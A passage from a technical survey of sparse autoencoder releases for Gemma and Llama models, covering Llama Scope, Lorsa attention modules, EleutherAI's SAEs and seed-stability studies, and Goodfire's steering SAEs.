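McDougall and colleagues repeated the sparsity and fidelity test with the same number and length of sequences, and presented the results mostly as curves. Overall, FVU was again similar across the three sites, and delta loss was again higher in the residual stream. On the residual stream of the 1B model, wider SAEs and higher L0s improved reconstruction without much effect on interpretability.

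This time the interpretability scores came only from a language model, which wrote a description of each latent and then took a detection test. The only human ratings of Gemma Scope latents in these papers are therefore still those from 2024, which covered SAEs trained without the Matryoshka method. In the new scores, latents that fired more often did slightly worse, which fits the decision to penalise them.

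McDougall and colleagues trained transcoders and CLTs with and without skip connections on the same models, and the skip connections improved the balance between L0 and FVU for both. This makes skip connections the best-supported of the new design choices. They report no such comparison for the Matryoshka loss or the new sparsity penalties on Gemma 3. The SAEs may well be better than the old recipe would have produced, but the published results don't show by how much, or which change was responsible. The new SAEs were also trained on text from Gemma 3's own pretraining distribution instead of Gemma 1's. That might have fixed the weakness on Europarl, but McDougall and colleagues didn't repeat the multilingual test.

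## Llama Scope, the full-model suite for Llama 3.1 8B

OpenMOSS released Llama Scope on 29 October 2024, three months after Gemma Scope. It covers only the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, but it covers every layer, which makes it the closest Llama equivalent to Gemma Scope.

### What the suite contains

Each of the 32 layers has networks at four sites: ordinary SAEs for the residual stream after the layer, the attention output and the MLP output, and transcoders for the MLP. Every site has one network with 32,768 latents and another with 131,072, which OpenMOSS calls 32K and 128K. Google labels the larger width 131K. That makes 32 × 4 × 2 = 256 networks. The Llama Scope paper calls all of them SAEs, although 64 are transcoders.

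In the file names, L15R-8x means layer 15, residual stream, with eight times as many latents as the activation has dimensions (8 × 4,096 = 32,768). A, M and TC stand for attention, MLP and transcoder, and 32x marks the larger width.

Counting encoder and decoder weights but not biases, the whole suite has

$$32 \times 4 \times (32{,}768 + 131{,}072) \times 2 \times 4{,}096 \approx 172 \text{ billion}$$

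weights, about 21 times as many as Llama 3.1 8B itself. At two bytes per weight, the full set would take up about 344 gigabytes. Few projects need all of it, though, and a single network takes up about 0.5 gigabytes at the smaller width or 2.1 at the larger.

The suite has about 21 million latents in total, fewer than some dictionaries other groups had already trained. The model card by He and colleagues lists SAEs with up to 34 million latents for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Those SAEs describe one layer of a model whose weights are private, whereas OpenMOSS spread its latents over 128 places in a model that anyone can download. This makes the suite much more useful for following a computation through the network, but less useful for finding very rare concepts at one layer.

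In the model card, OpenMOSS marks the 128K attention SAEs as "Not recommended" because many of their latents are inactive. These 32 SAEs hold a fifth of the suite's latents, so the usable total is noticeably smaller than 21 million. OpenMOSS had seen the same problem in GPT-2 Small, both in SAEs trained on the attention heads' separate outputs and in those trained on the combined output. The card suggests that attention outputs may not contain enough features to fill a wide dictionary, but it describes the cause as uncertain.

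OpenMOSS later found what looks like a better explanation. According to the release notes on *Llamascopium*, OpenMOSS's page for its training software, work from August 2025 identified low-rank structure in attention outputs as the key cause of dead latents. Low-rank means that the outputs lie mostly in a small part of the available space. If they filled only a quarter of the 4,096 dimensions, a latent that started in a random direction would have, on average, three-quarters of its squared length outside the space they occupy. It would respond weakly from the start and could easily lose out to latents better aligned with the outputs.

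As a remedy, the group proposes Active Subspace Initialization, which starts the latents inside the part of the space that the outputs use. If this explanation is right, the unused latents in Llama Scope reflect how the SAEs were initialized more than how many features attention has, and wider attention SAEs might be worth trying again.

### The training recipe

Meta hasn't published the text it used to train Llama 3.1, so OpenMOSS used SlimPajama, a large public collection of web pages, code, books and papers, and cut each document to 1,024 tokens. The cut limits the memory and compute needed to produce activations, but it leaves the SAEs with no training data from later in long documents. Using public text makes the training easier for outsiders to repeat than Google's, which relied on private text.

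Next, OpenMOSS rescaled the activations. Gemma Scope does this mainly so that one sparsity coefficient works at every layer and site. TopK autoencoders have no sparsity coefficient, but rescaling still keeps their reconstruction errors and gradients similar in size across layers and sites, which makes it easier to use the same training settings for all of them.

The third step changes how TopK picks its latents. Ordinary TopK ranks them by their raw scores, which works well if every decoder column has the same length. If the lengths vary, a latent with a modest score and a long column can matter more to the reconstruction than one with a high score and a short column. He and colleagues therefore multiply each score by the length of the latent's decoder column before choosing:

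$$\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i \in S(x)} z_i\,d_i, \qquad S(x) = \text{the } K \text{ latents with the largest } z_i\,\lVert d_i \rVert_2$$

Here $z_i$ is the latent's score and $d_i$ is its decoder column. Suppose an activation is the sum of two perpendicular contributions. Latent A has a score of 3 and a column of length 1, so it contributes a vector of length 3. Latent B has a score of 2 and a column of length 2, so it contributes a vector of length 4. With $K = 1$, ordinary TopK keeps A and leaves a squared error of 16, while the modified rule keeps B and leaves an error of 9.

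The modified rule also doesn't require holding every column at length one during training. Doubling a latent's column length and halving its score leaves the product of the two unchanged, so the ranking doesn't depend on how training divides a latent's strength between encoder and decoder.

OpenMOSS also started with a larger $K$ and lowered it to 50 over the first 10% of training, which gives more latents a chance to learn early on. A latent outside the top $K$ for a token contributes nothing to the reconstruction, so it gets no gradient from that token. With $K$ at 50, fewer than one in 2,600 latents of a 128K-wide SAE get a gradient from a given token. Early in training, the selection of latents is close to arbitrary, and a latent with a poor starting direction might never be selected and so never improve.

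As a last step after training, OpenMOSS replaced the TopK rule with a JumpReLU threshold. The number of active latents can now vary from token to token, and whether a latent fires no longer depends on other latents' scores. To check one latent under TopK, a researcher has to compute the scores of all 131,072, which takes about 537 million multiplications. With a threshold, the researcher needs only that latent's score, which takes 4,096 multiplications.

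The conversion can mislead people who look only at the released files. The configuration on Neuronpedia's page for one of the residual-stream SAEs, *4-LLAMASCOPE-RES-32K*, lists the architecture as JumpReLU, the same as Gemma Scope's. But Google's SAEs learned their thresholds during training, whereas OpenMOSS added thresholds to SAEs that had been trained with TopK. A study comparing the two suites therefore also compares two training methods, two language models and two collections of text.

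According to He and colleagues, a single A100, a common Nvidia data-centre GPU, is enough to train the SAEs. A rough calculation supports this even for the wider ones. With 32-bit numbers and the usual Adam optimizer, which stores two extra values per weight, a 128K-wide SAE needs about 17 gigabytes for its weights, gradients and optimizer values. Llama 3.1 8B needs another 16 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. That leaves about 47 gigabytes for activations on an 80-gigabyte A100.

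The paper doesn't state how many tokens each SAE was trained on. By Gao and colleagues' rule that the number of training tokens required grows as width to the power 0.6, a 128K-wide SAE needs about 2.3 times as many as a 32K-wide one. Without token counts, readers can't tell whether the wider SAEs had enough training, or estimate how much compute the whole suite took to train.

### How Llama Scope did in OpenMOSS's own tests

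He and colleagues compared their TopK SAEs with ReLU SAEs that had an L0 of about 150. The TopK SAEs had an L0 of 50 with equal or better fidelity, so a person trying to understand what the model is doing on a token has about a third as many latents to read. This result isn't very surprising, since TopK avoids shrinkage. It shows that the recipe improves on the older method, but not how it compares with Google's, because the baseline used ReLU.

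The team had GPT-4o score 768 latents for interpretability. A manual check found about 10% of latents uninterpretable. At that rate, a 32K-wide SAE would have around 3,300 latents with no clear meaning. Someone exploring the model can skip these, but they are more of a problem for someone explaining a particular output, because an uninterpretable latent may be an important step in producing it.

The team also tested text longer than the 1,024 tokens used in training, and reconstruction error rose by 12%. For example, an SAE that left 25% of the variance unexplained on short text would leave 28% unexplained on longer text. This fairly small loss suggests that most of what the SAEs learned carries over, but a few latents could fail badly without raising the average much. Llama 3.1 can read about 128,000 tokens at once, and if the model has features that appear only in very long documents, the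 SAEs could not have learned them.

To test fidelity on chat models, He and colleagues inserted a base-model SAE at layer 15, about halfway through the network, in both the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Delta LM loss was 0.162 on the base model and 0.090 on the instruction-tuned one. This means the geometric mean of the probability assigned to the correct next token fell by about 15% on the base model and 9% on the instruction-tuned one.

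It would be odd if an SAE worked better on a model it wasn't trained on, and He and colleagues caution against reading much into the gap. The two models start from different losses, so a smaller rise in loss doesn't necessarily mean a more accurate reconstruction. The more useful finding is that the SAE doesn't fail on the chat model. Llama Scope has no SAE trained on the chat model, so the test can't show how much better one would do.

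The team also matched latents between SAEs of the two widths to see what a larger dictionary adds, which is how it found the Brexit latent mentioned earlier. It presents this latent as evidence that feature splitting can uncover new features. However, the narrower SAE might still represent Brexit by combining several latents, such as ones for Britain, referendums and leaving an organisation, and a search for only the single nearest match would miss that.

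### Coverage compared with Gemma Scope

The table compares Llama Scope with the original Gemma Scope, since Gemma Scope 2 came out more than a year later.

| | Llama Scope | Gemma Scope |
|---|---|---|
| Models with SAEs on every layer | Llama 3.1 8B base | Gemma 2 2B base and 9B base |
| SAE sites on those layers | residual stream, attention output, MLP output | residual stream, attention heads' outputs, MLP output |
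| SAE widths on those layers | 32K, 128K | 16K and 65K for 2B; 16K and 131K for 9B |
| Wider SAEs | none | 262K to 1M on selected layers of 2B and 9B |
| Transcoders | every layer of the 8B model, at 32K and 128K | every layer of the 2B model, at 16K |
| Sparsity levels per SAE site and width | one, from training with K = 50 | several, about five on average |
| Other model sizes | none | three layers of 27B base |
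| SAEs trained on a chat model | none | three layers of instruction-tuned 9B |
| Training text | public | private |

Llama Scope's clearest advantage over Gemma Scope is its transcoders. In late 2024, ready-made transcoders were available for every layer of Llama 3.1 8B, but not for Gemma 2 9B. The comparison in the model card understates this advantage because it lists transcoders for Gemma Scope without mentioning that they exist only for the 2B model. Llama 3.1 8B should also handle harder tasks than Gemma 2 2B, which gives researchers more behaviour worth tracing.

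Gemma Scope's advantage is that it offers several L0s for the same site and width, so a researcher who finds an interesting latent can check whether it also appears in a sparser or denser SAE. If it doesn't, the finding may reflect the SAE more than the language model. Llama Scope users can compare two widths, but to vary the sparsity they would have to train their own SAEs.

Llama 3.1 also comes in sizes of 70 and 405 billion parameters, but Llama Scope covers only the 8B model, so researchers cannot use it to study whether features change with scale. Those studying refusals or jailbreaks have to apply its base-model SAEs to the chat model, where the SAEs may miss something important.

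### SAEs for a Llama model trained to reason

A few months later, OpenMOSS partly filled the gap in finetuned models with Llama Scope R1, which Neuronpedia's *DeepSeek-R1-Dist-Llama-8B* dates to February 2025. These SAEs are for a version of Llama 3.1 8B that DeepSeek had trained on the written-out reasoning of its much larger R1 model. They cover only the residual stream, with 32K latents.

The folders in OpenMOSS's *Llama-Scope-R1-Distill* describe three mixtures of training text, each totaling 800 million, presumably tokens. One is all SlimPajama, one is all OpenR1-Math-220k, a collection of worked solutions to math problems, and one is half of each. Researchers can use these to test whether an SAE must be trained on reasoning text to find the features a reasoning model uses. DeepMind faced a similar question with chat SAEs, and here the alternatives are available to download.

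The files seem to cover every layer. A 32K-wide SAE stored in 32-bit numbers takes up about 1.07 gigabytes, so three versions for each of 32 layers would come to 103 gigabytes, which matches the listed size of the repository. The model card that OpenMOSS published with the files contains only the licence. It has no test results or advice on which mixture to use, so users would have to evaluate the SAEs themselves before relying on them.

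### Sparse attention modules

OpenMOSS's next release for Llama dealt with attention. An SAE on attention outputs can show what attention wrote to the residual stream, but not why the layer attended to one earlier token rather than another. In April 2025, He, Wang and colleagues introduced Low-Rank Sparse Attention (Lorsa) in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*. Lorsa replaces a layer's attention in roughly the way a transcoder replaces its MLP. They trained Lorsa modules for every layer of Llama 3.1 8B and of the much smaller Pythia-160M.

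An ordinary attention head determines how much weight to give each earlier token and what information to copy from those tokens. Individual heads are often hard to interpret, and He and colleagues think this is because of attention superposition, in which one head can do several unrelated things and one operation can be spread over several heads. They found that about a quarter of the units Lorsa learned were spread across multiple original heads.

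Lorsa uses far more heads, and each does much less. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 attention heads per layer, while its Lorsa replacement has 32,768, of which only 128 are active on any token. Each Lorsa head reads a single number from every token and writes along a single direction. For head $h$ at token $i$,

$$z_i^h = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}^h\,v_j^h, \qquad \text{Lorsa}(x)_i = \sum_{h \in \text{top } 128} z_i^h\,w^h$$

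where $A_{ij}^h$ is the weight the head gives to token $j$, $v_j^h$ is the number it reads there, and $w^h$ is its output direction. Training minimises the squared difference between this output and the output of the real attention layer. Since $z_i^h$ is a sum over tokens, a researcher can see directly how much each token contributed to a head's activation.

Giving every Lorsa head its own full-size set of weights for choosing tokens would take over a million weights per head, which is far too many. Zhengfu He and colleagues tried smaller sets, but performance dropped significantly, so they had each group of 128 heads share one full-size set. This brings the total to 16,384 weights per head. A layer then needs about 537 million weights, eight times their count for the original attention layer. All 32 layers come to 17 billion, a tenth of the size of Llama Scope. They trained on 800 million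 tokens, which they say was enough for the modules to converge.

For example, on the prompt "36+62=", three Lorsa heads in Llama 3.1 8B move information about the first number to the end of the prompt. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, one to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and one to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 fits all three. Another three heads identify the second number in the same way. The team found such heads by path patching, which removes a head's output and measures the effect on the model's behaviour, so there is evidence that the heads influence the model's behaviour as well as being active on sums.

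There is less evidence about how interpretable Lorsa heads are in general. In automated tests on 100 heads or latents per group, Lorsa scored significantly better than attention SAEs in 6 of 24 comparisons and significantly worse in 3, with no significant difference in the other 15. That supports the claim that the two are about equally interpretable, but all of these tests used Pythia-160M, which is about fifty times smaller than Llama 3.1 8B. Scores also fell in deeper layers, and Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, so the results may not hold for it.

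### Work beyond Llama

OpenMOSS has since put much of its effort into other models and general tools. Its training software, originally called Language-Model-SAEs and now Llamascopium, supports Lorsa, crosscoders and cross-layer transcoders as well as ordinary SAEs. In September 2025, OpenMOSS announced a study that used crosscoders to track how features develop during pretraining. Such studies require saved copies of a model from different stages of training, which Meta hasn't released for Llama 3.1.

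In February 2026 the group combined transcoders with Lorsa in what it calls Complete Replacement Models, which make both the MLPs and the attention layers sparse. The networks released for this are called Llama Scope 2, but they are for Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from Alibaba. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) announced in April that people could generate attribution graphs for Qwen3-1.7B with these networks. The group may have chosen Qwen because a model about a fifth of the size of Llama 3.1 8B takes much less compute to run and to train on. Llama didn't lack the basic parts, since it already had OpenMOSS transcoders and Lorsa modules at every layer.

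## The partial releases by EleutherAI and Goodfire

EleutherAI published SAEs for Llama 3 8B in early July 2024, before Llama Scope and about three weeks before Gemma Scope, but left many of them unfinished. In January 2025, Goodfire published SAEs for two Llama chat models, covering only one layer of each.

### EleutherAI's four sets

EleutherAI's *sae-llama-3-8b-32x* covers the residual stream of Llama 3 8B, the predecessor of Llama 3.1 8B. As in Llama Scope's file names, "32x" means a width of 131,072 latents. The commit history shows that this set was online by 9 July 2024. EleutherAI followed it three days later with *sae-llama-3-8b-32x-v2*, trained on about 8.5 billion tokens from RedPajama v2, a public collection of web text. This second set has SAEs for the token embeddings (the vectors that enter the first layer), every odd-numbered layer from 1 to 29, and layer 24.

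Only the layer 24 SAE was trained on all 8.5 billion tokens. The other sixteen are early checkpoints saved after 7,000 training steps. If each step used 32 sequences of 2,049 tokens, as in a later EleutherAI study, that comes to about 460 million tokens, or a twentieth of the sample. EleutherAI promises updates in the model card as training continues, but ten months later it still listed only the July files. Anyone who uses this set to compare layers may therefore mistake differences in training for differences between the layers.

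Meta released Llama 3.1 on 23 July 2024, and EleutherAI moved on to that model. EleutherAI's *sae-llama-3.1-8b-32x* covers only the MLPs of layers 23 and 29. *sae-llama-3.1-8b-64x* covers both the MLPs and the residual stream at the same two layers, with twice as many latents.

| Set | Online | Sites | Latents per SAE | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, 32x | by 9 July 2024 | residual stream | 131,072 | RedPajama; token count not given |
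| Llama 3 8B, 32x, v2 | 12–16 July 2024 | embeddings, odd layers 1–29, layer 24 | 131,072 | layer 24 finished; the rest at 7,000 steps |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 32x | late July to mid-August 2024 | MLPs of layers 23 and 29 | 131,072 | RedPajama v2 sample, about 8.5 billion tokens |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 64x | probably August or September 2024 | residual stream and MLPs of layers 23 and 29 | 262,144 | same sample, with MultiTopK |

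Only the Llama 3 sets clearly came out before Gemma Scope. The Llama 3.1 dates are estimates based on the age of the files. EleutherAI's 32x files were about two months old on 27 September 2024, and its 64x files were eight months old in early May 2025. The *Llama3.1-8B* page on Neuronpedia, a site for browsing SAE latents, gives July 2024 for the 64x set. But it also gives July for Llama Scope, which came out in October, so its dates may refer to the language model.

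So Google was not the first to offer SAEs for a modern open model of this size. But the SAEs that were clearly available earlier covered only the residual stream of a model that Meta replaced the same month. EleutherAI's model cards also give no L0, reconstruction error or interpretability scores, so users have to measure the SAEs' quality themselves.

### Training without stored activations

EleutherAI trained these SAEs with its own library, originally called sae and now sparsify. Google saved activations to disk and reused them, but EleutherAI's library computes them during training. It runs a batch of text through the language model, collects the activations at the chosen sites, updates the SAEs and discards the activations.

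This saves a lot of storage. At two bytes per number, the activations from one residual-stream site in Llama 3 8B over 8.5 billion tokens would fill about 70 terabytes. A group with a few GPUs and no large storage system can still train on that much text.

The drawback is that every new training run has to run the language model again. By the usual rule of thumb, running a model takes two operations per weight on each token, and training one takes six. Llama 3 8B therefore needs about 16 billion operations per token, while training a 131K-wide SAE needs about 6.4 billion. Most of the compute for a single SAE goes into producing the activations, and a group that tries five training settings one after another has to produce them five times. The method is better suited to someone who already knows which SAE to train than to someone still comparing training settings.

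### Using one SAE at several sparsity levels

An ordinary TopK SAE can reconstruct activations poorly if a user changes $K$ after training. Suppose an SAE trained with $K = 1$ has one latent pointing along (1, 0) and another along (0.8, 0.6), with matching encoder directions and no biases. For the activation (3, 0), their scores are 3 and 2.4. With $K = 1$, the SAE keeps only the first latent and reconstructs the activation perfectly. With $K = 2$, it adds the second latent's contribution, giving (4.92, 1.44) and a squared error of 5.76. Training never penalised the second latent's score on this activation because TopK always discarded it.

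MultiTopK fixes this by training the SAE at more than one value of $K$. Gao and colleagues, who introduced the method, found that two terms were enough to make an SAE usable across a range of $K$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x-\hat{x}_{K}\rVert_2^2 + \tfrac{1}{8}\lVert x-\hat{x}_{4K}\rVert_2^2$$

Here $\hat{x}_K$ is the reconstruction from the $K$ highest-scoring latents. In the example, the second term would include the unwanted contribution, so training would push the second latent's score down.

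Users of EleutherAI's 64x SAEs can therefore choose a small $K$ to see the few strongest latents on a token, then raise it for a more accurate reconstruction. Gemma Scope offers separate SAEs for different L0s, and a latent in one may not have a counterpart in another. With MultiTopK, the dictionary stays the same as $K$ changes, so finding a latent at several values of $K$ isn't evidence that a separately trained SAE would also find it.

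### Training the same SAE twice

EleutherAI tested how often separately trained SAEs learn the same features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed, which determines the starting weights. If SAEs recover a single true list of the model's features, the seed should make little difference.

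The main experiment used TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on the sixth MLP of Pythia 160M, each trained on 8 billion tokens. Two SAEs can contain the same latents in different orders, so Paulo and Belrose first paired the latents using the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. They measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between two latents' directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

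They paired the latents once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. A latent counted as shared only if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine of at least 0.7 each time. A match at that threshold is very unlikely to be chance, even though it allows an angle of about 45 degrees. Pythia 160M's activations have 768 dimensions, and two random directions in a space that large typically have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero.

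Paulo and Belrose found that only 42% of latents were shared between training runs, and only 30% for SAEs with 131K latents on an MLP in Llama. The abstract of the ICLR 2026 version of their paper lists the model as Llama 3 8B, while the methods section lists Llama 3.1 8B and the RedPajama v2 text. These details resemble those of EleutherAI's public 32x SAEs for Llama 3.1, so a second training run of those SAEs might well share only about a third of its latents with the first.

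These percentages aren't very precise. EleutherAI's blog post on the same work gives 53% for Pythia instead of 42%. Either way, about half the latents in one SAE have no close match in the other.

Even with nine seeds, about 35% of the latents in a typical SAE had no match in any of the other eight. This share fell as Paulo and Belrose added seeds, but a curve that levels off above zero fitted the decline much better than one that falls to zero. Some latents may therefore never reappear, although nine seeds are too few to be sure.

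The unmatched latents had lower interpretability scores on average, but some scored very well. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 on the detection test, compared with an average of 0.72. Its cosine similarity with its assigned partner in the other SAE was only 0.10, and the partner seemed to fire on characters inside longer words. A lawyer studying how the model handles citations would have found this latent useful, but might have found nothing like it in the SAE trained with the other seed.

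Agreement between seeds fell when the SAEs had more latents or a higher $K$, and rose with longer training. This is another reason to be careful with EleutherAI's unfinished Llama 3 SAEs. On GPT-2, ReLU and Gated SAEs trained with an L1 penalty agreed more across seeds than TopK SAEs did. EleutherAI suspected that JumpReLU would behave like TopK, but didn't test this in these experiments.

### How much the disagreement matters

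A later study suggests that the unmatched latents matter less than one would expect from their number. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on the residual stream of GPT-2. For each latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs had a latent whose decoder direction matched it with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of them. Most latents reappeared in nearly every SAE and a smaller group in almost none, with relatively few in between.

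To find out which latents mattered, they removed some from the SAE's reconstruction and measured how much worse the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions became. They removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones, because unstable latents fire less often, but removing the stable ones still did much more harm to both. Of the descriptions of unstable latents, 38.9% mentioned substrings, compared with 11.3% for stable ones. Stable latents more often represented phrases or broader meanings.

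Gerasimov and colleagues also found that unstable latents from different seeds covered much the same part of the activation space, though their individual directions differed. Positions on a map can be described equally well using north and east or north-east and south-east. Similarly, two SAEs can use different axes for the same plane, and neither set is the correct one. In such cases, the latents as a group provide information about the model, but the meaning of a single latent depends partly on how the SAE divided the space.

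GPT-2 and these SAEs are small, so the reassuring result may not hold for Llama 3.1 8B, where Paulo and Belrose found much less agreement. For now, it seems safest to treat a public SAE as one useful description of a layer. If steering a latent changes the model's behaviour, that effect is real whether or not an SAE trained with another seed would have the same latent. But the absence of a latent for some concept is only weak evidence that the model doesn't represent it.

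A researcher who wants to rely on one latent should look for it in an independently trained SAE. Llama 3.1 8B is convenient for this because Llama Scope covers every layer, including the two that EleutherAI covers. The same check is harder with Gemma Scope. DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in the collection used the same seed, so SAEs of the same size may have started from the same weights. A latent that recurs at several sparsity levels (L0s) might therefore still be missing from an SAE trained with a different seed.

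### Goodfire's preview for Llama 3 8B

Goodfire had the more commercial aim of letting people change a chat model's behaviour by adjusting latents. In September 2024 it put a demo for Llama 3 8B Instruct online. Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* describes an SAE on the residual stream at layer 19, trained with ReLU and an L1 penalty.

By then TopK and JumpReLU were both available and did better on the usual measures. Goodfire chose the older method partly because the newer ones seemed to produce some latents that fired extremely often, and investigating this would have delayed the demo. DeepMind later added a penalty to Gemma Scope 2 to deal with such latents.

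Goodfire trained its autoencoders on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million real conversations between people and chatbots. It also tried web text and a model without chat training. Both gave interesting latents, but these worked less well in chat. Goodfire guesses that many latents that control a chat model's behaviour fire on the special tokens that mark a conversation. For example, a latent that makes the model answer in a certain style might fire only at the start of its reply, and web pages don't contain replies from the model.

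Goodfire also tried training on a mix of chat data and web text. The latents became more varied, but more of them were dead or rarely fired, and the team thought the interpretable ones were less useful for steering. The team suggests that a latent becomes interpretable before it becomes useful for steering, so spreading the same amount of training over more topics leaves each latent undertrained. This explanation is plausible, but the team based it on an impression of the results and didn't publish a controlled comparison.

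### How Goodfire steers a model

To steer, Goodfire runs the SAE on an activation, changes one or more latents and puts the result back into the model. The SAE's imperfect reconstruction would damage the model even if nobody touched a latent, so Goodfire adds the reconstruction error back:

$$\tilde{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\tilde{f} + b_{\text{dec}} + (x-\hat{x}) = x + W_{\text{dec}}\,(\tilde{f}-f)$$

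Here $f$ holds the original latent values and $\tilde{f}$ the changed ones. Raising a latent from 2 to 5 adds three times its direction to the activation and leaves everything the SAE failed to capture unchanged. An SAE that reconstructs poorly can therefore still be good for steering, as long as the chosen direction has the right effect.

The demo also suggested which latents to change. Goodfire took the logit (the raw score that the model turns into a probability) of the word the model had just produced and subtracted the average logit of all words. It then calculated how sensitive this difference was to each latent and added up the results over the conversation so far. Subtracting the average avoids suggesting latents that merely raise every word's score.

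Changing some latents had strong effects, while changing others that looked very similar had almost none. Goodfire suspects that the model builds some features over several layers. If the model adds half of a feature after layer 19, changing the SAE's latent affects only the half already there. SAEs on later layers could test this explanation, but the preview included none.

The preview also had latents that fire on much the same inputs, which Goodfire calls echoes. The L1 penalty is the same for two latents with a value of ½ as for one with a value of 1, so it doesn't discourage echoes. Raising a single echo was usually enough to produce a behaviour, but suppressing the behaviour often required lowering several. So if lowering one latent doesn't change a behaviour, the latent may still be related to it.

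Goodfire's labels, which Claude wrote, were another problem. Many of the most influential latents fire on punctuation or special tokens, and Claude tended to describe the token instead of the information the model had stored there. So the labels were least reliable for some of the latents that users would most want to change.

### Llama 3.3 70B and the open weights

On 23 December 2024, Goodfire launched Ember, a paid API to Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B with SAEs attached. It promised in the announcement to publish the SAEs themselves within weeks.

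Sources give different release dates for the weights. Goodfire's blog index dates the announcement 10 January 2025, and its file pages on the model-sharing site Hugging Face show both SAEs as last updated on 11 January. Neuronpedia's *Llama3.3-70B-IT* gives February 2025, which may be when Neuronpedia added the SAE. The January date is the better one to use because it comes from Goodfire and fits the file dates.

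Goodfire released one residual-stream SAE for each of two Llama models. *Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-SAE-l19* covers layer 19 of 32 and has an L0 of 91. *Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct-SAE-l50* covers layer 50 of 80 and has an L0 of 121. Goodfire trained both on activations from the chat models themselves, using text from LMSYS-Chat-1M. This text was much closer to how people use these models than the text DeepMind used to train its original chat SAEs.

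The 70B SAE's width can be calculated from its file size, though the model card doesn't state it. Goodfire lists a 4.3-gigabyte weights file in 32-bit numbers, and Llama 3.3 70B's activations have 8,192 numbers, which works out at 65,536 latents. That is eight latents for each number in the activation, compared with 32 or 64 in EleutherAI's SAEs.

The modest width fits Goodfire's view of steering. In *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B*, McGrath, Balsam and colleagues (2024) write that SAEs narrower and sparser than usual steer better in their experience, but they give no measurements or explanation. One likely reason is that a wide SAE splits a concept among many latents, so changing any one has only a partial effect. A wide SAE's extra accuracy also matters less when Goodfire's method adds the reconstruction error back.

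McGrath and colleagues expect the opposite for classification, which uses latents to sort text into categories. A wide SAE may help there because the classifier can use its finer distinctions, and an early or late layer may suit the task better than a middle one. An SAE designed for steering may therefore not be the best choice for building classifiers.

Goodfire's SAEs are "sparser than usual" only by the standards of older ReLU SAEs, such as OpenMOSS's baseline. They have roughly twice as many active latents on each token as Llama Scope's, which have an L0 of about 50.

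### What Goodfire removed

Goodfire deleted harmful and dead latents before making the SAEs available. McGrath and colleagues put the share deleted at about 30% for the 8B model and 3.5% for the 70B model. Most of the harmful latents concerned graphic descriptions of crimes, which appear in the LMSYS conversations. Goodfire trained both SAEs on the same conversations, so the gap probably comes mostly from dead latents.

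McGrath writes in *Our Approach to Safety at Goodfire* that the company filtered harmful latents before launching Ember, its hosted service. Goodfire also states in both model cards that it removed toxic latents before releasing the open weights. The percentages come from the December post about the hosted service. They probably apply to the open weights too, since Goodfire describes these as the SAEs that power Ember, but it gives no figures in the model cards.

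Goodfire's 70B file is 4.3 gigabytes, but it would be about 4.1 if the company had cut 3.5% of the latents out of a 65,536-wide SAE. Goodfire may instead have left those latents in place and set their weights to zero, in which case about 2,300 of the SAE's latents would do nothing.

This filtering is a drawback for safety research. Someone studying how Llama represents violent requests may be looking for the latents that Goodfire removed, and could wrongly conclude that the model has none. Goodfire offered the removed latents to safety researchers who asked by email.

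The open weights also depended on the hosted service for their labels, which the model cards directed users to look up in Ember. By February 2026 Goodfire had deprecated its SAE demo and API. Researchers can still run the weights themselves, and Neuronpedia later added its own descriptions of the 70B SAE's features.

### What people can do with one layer of a 70B model

McGrath and colleagues demonstrated the 70B SAE by asking the model about the Andromeda galaxy while raising a latent for pirate speech. Claude scored each answer from 0 to 100 for being coherent and sounding like a pirate. At a strength of 0.4, a few pirate phrases appeared, and at about 0.5 the whole style changed. At 0.6, most facts were still correct, apart from the galaxy's size. At 1, many facts were wrong, and the model had begun giving measurements in nautical units such as knots.

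At a steering strength of 1.4, every factual claim was wrong, yet Claude still gave the answer a high score because nobody had asked it to check facts. Anyone who chose the strength by that score alone could end up with a model that sounds convincingly like a pirate but gets the astronomy wrong. Steering tests should therefore measure accuracy separately from style, though this test covers only one latent and one question, so it doesn't show how often steering damages a model's knowledge.

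This kind of experiment is more informative on a large chat model, because a small model might get the facts wrong even without steering. McGrath and colleagues don't know how steering damages the model's recall of facts. Finding out would mean following the change through the 29 layers after layer 50, but Goodfire published no SAEs for those layers.

Using Ember, Goodfire built a version of a Llama model that detects latents associated with jailbreak attempts and, when they fire, raises a latent for refusing. One layer is enough for this, since the system only has to recognise an attempt and respond. Goodfire reports that the modified model was drastically more resistant to prompts from StrongREJECT, a public set of harmful requests, without loss of performance. It is important to check how often the model refuses harmless requests, because a model that refuses everything would also resist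 every jailbreak.

Goodfire also tried classification with the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. It built a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions, to judge the sentiment of financial text from three latents: partial ownership stakes, gradual improvement and business expansion. The tree was right 75% of the time, which means little without knowing how accurate a simple guess would be. But a person can read the whole classifier and see why it made a mistake, though the tree doesn't show how the model came to represent "gradual improvement" at layer 19.

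## Transcoders and circuit tracing on Gemma and Llama

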